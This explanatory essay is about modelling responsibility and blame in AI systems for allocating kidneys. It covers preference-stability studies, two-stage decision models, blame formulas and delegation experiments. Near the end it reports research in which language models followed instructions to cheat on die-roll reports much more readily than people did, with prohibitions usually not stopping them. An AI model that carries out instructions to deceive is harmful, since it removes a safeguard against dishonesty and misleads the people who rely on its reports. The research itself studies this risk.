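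A modeller can still account for a patient's past in the score, for instance by subtracting 3 years for patients who caused their own illness. Some philosophers think a utility function can include such considerations, and others have described how hard this is. The modeller has to decide how many years of someone's life the blame is worth. A fixed penalty also leaves out the conditions people attach to blame. One participant cared whether the patient had been warned, and several hesitated to count obesity against patients because genes or poverty can cause it.

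The two kinds of responsibility are also easy to confuse in data. If the records contain only how much each patient used to drink, a model will learn one weight for drinking that mixes prediction with blame. It will then be wrong about patients who have stopped, because sobriety should remove the concern about the future, but people who judge patients by their past will still blame them. Researchers could separate the two by repeating each choice with a patient who has completed addiction treatment. Some participants said they would want to know whether a patient had done so.

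### How people describe their own method

After the three choices, Keswani and colleagues asked participants how well each of five strategies described the way they had decided. Participants gave the highest ratings to weighting the facts and adding up the weights, followed by applying a series of if-then rules. They gave lower ratings to going with their gut, choosing the option they would regret least, and choosing the one that gave them the most satisfaction or pride.

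These ratings do not show that feelings played little part. Participants who said they used weights could say only which facts mattered more, not by how much. Many also confused the method they had used with the one they would recommend to a hospital. They had just spent the interview explaining their reasons to a researcher, and may have been embarrassed to admit deciding a matter of life and death by gut feeling. Keswani and colleagues found the reasons people gave while choosing more informative than the ratings, but those reasons are also self-reports, and the choices were hypothetical.

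### The same question ten times

The two shared cases came from Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Most surveys of moral preferences ask each question once. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated six of the pairs throughout. They shuffled the order of the patients and of the facts about them to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

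The larger of the two studies included 52 people in its analysis. On the three easy repeated pairs, where almost everyone agreed, people departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time. On the three contested pairs, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

People took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain this inconsistency. In one contested pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. Boerstler and colleagues also used each person's choices to estimate how highly that person scored each patient. People were less consistent when the two patients' scores were close. On the contested pairs, the correlation between the score gap and consistency was 0.43.

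Ordinary value models can partly account for this, because the Bradley-Terry rule already predicts that people will waver when two scores are close. Under that rule, if someone picks the same patient 86% of the time, that patient's score is about 1.8 higher than the other's, and collecting more answers would make this estimate more precise.

In a second, less reassuring test, the researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, only a little more than the 73% for models of two different people. When the researchers simulated people who followed one fixed rule perfectly, models of the same simulated person agreed 89% of the time. Random slips could explain much of the gap between 80% and 89%, so the test doesn't prove that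 people changed their rules.

*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes repeatedly sampling people's preferences about kidney allocation, so that the results are more likely to reflect deeply held views than passing ones. This should help if people have a settled view but their answers vary with their mood. It helps less if they are still forming a view, like the four participants who changed their minds while explaining themselves, because averaging their answers from before and after the change would give a view they never held.

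### Models that follow people's steps

Several of the same researchers then tried to build a model that works the way people say they do. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, split a choice into two stages. A person first simplifies each fact, for example by turning the number of dependents into "some" or "none", and then combines the simplified facts. In the basic version, the chance of choosing patient A over patient B is

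P(A over B) = σ(sum over all facts i of [h_i(A) − h_i(B)])

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry rule, and h_i(A) is the number of points patient A gets for fact i. The model learns each h_i from the person's choices instead of assuming it is a straight line. A fuller version lets one fact change how another counts.

In the model for one participant, going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two, and the years a patient would gain counted only if the patient had no dependents. A linear model captured neither pattern.

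Cousins and colleagues tested their model on choices from both studies by Boerstler and colleagues, and on simulated people who followed rules from the interviews. The table shows how often each kind of model correctly predicted a choice it was not trained on.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
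| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

With real people, the two-stage model barely improved on a linear one, so its main advantage is that a person can read its rules and object to them. One interviewee worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process", and this model at least gives people rules to compare with their own thinking. But when two models predict choices equally well, we can't tell from the choices which one matches the person's thinking. The simulated people provide better evidence, because the researchers had written their rules and the two-stage model recovered the thresholds. Cousins and colleagues say that their assumptions describe an ideal decision-maker, for instance one who is never swayed by the order of the options. The model may therefore be a better description of how people would like to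 decide than of how they do.

### What language models do with the same patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to choose which patient should get a kidney in cases people had already decided. The models mostly agreed with the majority when one patient was better on every count, but differed over how to weigh one fact against another, including facts that bear on responsibility. People generally put a patient's age before their drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. In contested cases, the models often favored the patient with fewer serious crimes, even where people let dependents or drinking habits outweigh that difference.

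The models' answers also varied far less than people's. Across 14 choices, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of answers from the models, depending on the model. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it much more often than the models did.

Boerstler and colleagues found that one person who answered the same question many times would also give fairly uniform answers. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would ask one system its questions repeatedly, so that system's answers should reflect how the whole population judges. Their comparison is fair if the system is meant to represent a community, but it is less relevant to a model built to represent one doctor.

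After training on 3,960 decisions from 132 people, the most accurate of the four trained models predicted 77% of choices, up from 58%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did about as well. The trained models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. All the models in the study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

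### A formula for responsibility

Instead of learning from people's verdicts, a modeller can define responsibility directly. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the idea that an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This works badly for an election that someone wins by 11 votes to 0, because no single vote made a difference. They therefore ask how much else would have to change before one vote did. A person's degree of responsibility is

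1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person's act decisive. In the 11-0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides to make it 6-5. Then k is 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In an actual 6-5 vote, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1.

These numbers need not add up to 1. The eleven voters' responsibilities add up to almost 2, and the six voters' add up to 6. Halpern's later survey, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), warns that degree of responsibility doesn't behave like a probability.

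If a patient's heavy drinking and inherited disease would each have destroyed their kidneys, the kidney failure depends on the drinking only once we remove the disease, so the formula assigns the drinking a responsibility of 1/2. If drinking was the only cause, its responsibility is 1.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew before acting. For example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and none of them knows which one has the only live bullet. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10.

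The degree of blame depends on whose knowledge we use. A doctor who has never heard that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure has no blame for a death it causes if we go by what the doctor believed. If the warning was in the medical literature, a lawyer will argue that the doctor should have known, and by that standard the blame is high. The formula works with either standard, so the person applying it has to choose one.

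### Adding cost and intention

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, although they thought moral judgement needs both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, supply definitions of these missing parts. They compare what a person did with each thing the person could have done instead:

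blameworthiness = (increase in the chance of the bad outcome) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The person's blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. N is larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes costs count for less.

Suppose the courier forgot to load the parcel, which made the delay certain, and checking the list would have cut the chance of delay to 10% at a cost of 1. With N at 10, the courier's blameworthiness is 0.9 × 9/10 = 0.81. If snow had closed the road instead, and the only way to get the same reduction was to take a dangerous mountain pass at a cost of 9, it would be 0.9 × 1/10 = 0.09. These values fit a customer who wants a refund in the first case and accepts the delay in the second. But with N at 100, they become 0.89 and 0.82, which are nearly the same. The modeller has to choose N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect it to vary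 with the situation.

They define intention, roughly, by asking whether the person would still have had a reason to act if the outcome were going to happen anyway. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus and gain an inheritance. Sibella is having lunch at the same table. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were about to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

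This definition captures what someone was aiming at, but it doesn't reproduce the Knobe effect, in which people more readily call a side effect intentional when it is harmful. Knobe's company chairman would go ahead whether or not the side effect was going to happen anyway, so under this definition he intends neither the harmful side effect nor the helpful one.

A person can also be blameworthy for a harm they did not intend. Under the formula, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death, even though they meant only to save the five. A modeller still has to decide how far a good intention excuses the harm.

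Judging the blame of groups is harder still. Suppose 100 fishermen all overfish and the stock collapses. Each had good reason to expect the others to overfish, and to think that holding back had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the stock. If holding back costs nothing, each has a blameworthiness of 0.001, which adds up to 0.1 for all 100. Treated as a single agent, the group could easily have prevented the collapse, so its blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the earlier measure of responsibility might help divide the group's blame among its members, but they leave this for further research.

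The measures leave out other things that people consider, such as a person's role. A nurse and a visitor who both notice a wrong dose could prevent the same harm, but the nurse's role makes her silence worse. A number for blame also doesn't determine what should follow from it. Even if everyone agreed that a patient's responsibility for their illness was 1/2, they could disagree about whether the patient should lose a place on the waiting list because of it.

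### Leaving the decision to someone else

The doctor has to bear responsibility as well as judge it. Yang and Potters, who study how people shift blame, quote Machiavelli's advice that princes "ought to leave affairs of reproach to the management of others".

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether people can avoid blame for an unfair decision by delegating it. Participants could divide money fairly, divide it unfairly, or delegate the choice to another player. Other participants could then punish these players, which showed whom they held responsible. People who delegated could escape punishment for an unfair division, and wanting to escape it was a strong motive for delegating.

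The formulas above give different results for such a case. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 60% chance that a deputy will choose the unfair division, and neither would lose anything by being fair. The manager delegates, and the deputy is unfair. Either of them could have prevented this alone, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives both a responsibility of 1. Delegating raised the chance of an unfair division from 0 to 60%, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives the manager a blameworthiness of 0.6 and the deputy a blameworthiness of 1. The second result is closer to how Bartling and Fischbacher's participants treated delegation. It also implies that a manager who picks a deputy known to be ruthless should bear nearly full blame.

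Bartling and Fischbacher's simple measure of responsibility predicted punishment better than inequality aversion or reciprocity did. This is further evidence against value models that score only payoffs.

### Delegating to a machine

A human deputy can take the blame and the punishment for a decision, but as far as anyone knows, a machine can't be punished in any way that matters to it. When people shift blame to a machine, nobody may end up bearing it. In the experiment by Radke and colleagues, responders refused an unfair split less often when a computer had chosen it. But the proposers had not asked the computer to choose, so the result doesn't show what happens when people delegate a decision on purpose.

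In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied whether people are less honest when they delegate to a machine. Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules about what to report. When they only set a goal for the machine, on a dial from accuracy to profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

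People cheated most when they could get a dishonest report without having to ask for one. One explanation is that someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves that the machine worked out the details, whereas someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" knows exactly what they have ordered. Another is that a dial labelled "profit" looks like permission, since its designer seems to expect people to use it. If people cheat because they can avoid thinking about what they asked for, a system could state what it is about to do and ask them to confirm it. If they cheat because they think they have permission, the designer should remove the option.

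The same research gave written instructions to human and machine helpers, and the language models were far more likely than the people to obey instructions to cheat outright. Explicit prohibitions made the models less compliant but usually didn't stop them altogether. So delegating to a machine can remove two safeguards: the reluctance of the person who gives the order and that of the person who would otherwise carry it out.

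### Relief from guilt

One participant in Keswani and colleagues' interviews about kidney allocation wanted a computer to do "the cold math", so that whoever followed its answer would "not have to feel regret or guilt about it". But six wanted a human to make the final decision, and one found nothing scarier than an AI system that no longer recognised the value of a person's life. Of the 20 participants, 13 thought AI could be useful for this task, but 17 wanted caution and a good deal of human oversight.

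Guilt can make judgement worse. A committee member who dreads facing a family may choose the patient whose case is easiest to defend, or put off a decision while both patients get sicker. Some participants worried that their own lives had biased them, for example that being a parent made them favour patients with children, and hoped a machine would be more impartial. Guilt also doesn't make it easier to choose between two deserving patients, and a person who has to make many such choices may burn out.

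But guilt also gives people a reason to take care. Suppose a committee member can spend extra time on each patient's file, which takes 2 units of effort. One file in 20 contains a mistake that the extra time would catch, and missing it would bring 60 units of guilt on the same scale. Without the extra time, the expected guilt is 3, which outweighs the effort, so the member reads carefully. If a machine has already approved the file and the member would feel only half as guilty, the expected guilt falls to 1.5, and the member stops reading carefully. Stopping is sensible if the machine has made such mistakes much rarer, but the guilt would fall just as much if it hadn't.

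The die-rolling results don't show which effect is stronger in a hospital. Those participants gained money by cheating, and discomfort held them back, but a committee member gains nothing by choosing the wrong patient. Guilt on a committee mainly affects how much effort people make, which neither delegation experiment measured. Researchers could test this by planting errors in fictional patient files, telling half the readers that they will have to explain their choices to a family, and comparing how many errors each group finds with and without a machine's recommendation.

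The participant who wanted to be spared guilt wanted this only if people had programmed the computer to weigh the criteria fairly. Someone else must therefore have taken the care that the participant hoped to be excused from. That would have to be the developers who built the model and the hospital that adopted it, because the people whose choices trained it, like paid raters, never meet the patients. The participant also wanted humans to oversee the system.

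Overseeing a model keeps a doctor accountable only if the doctor can disagree with it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula bases blame on what a person should have known and how much they would have had to give up to act otherwise. A doctor who has an hour, the full file and the model's reasons can fairly be held responsible for approving a bad recommendation. If the hospital gives the doctor two minutes and only a score, the hospital deserves most of the blame.
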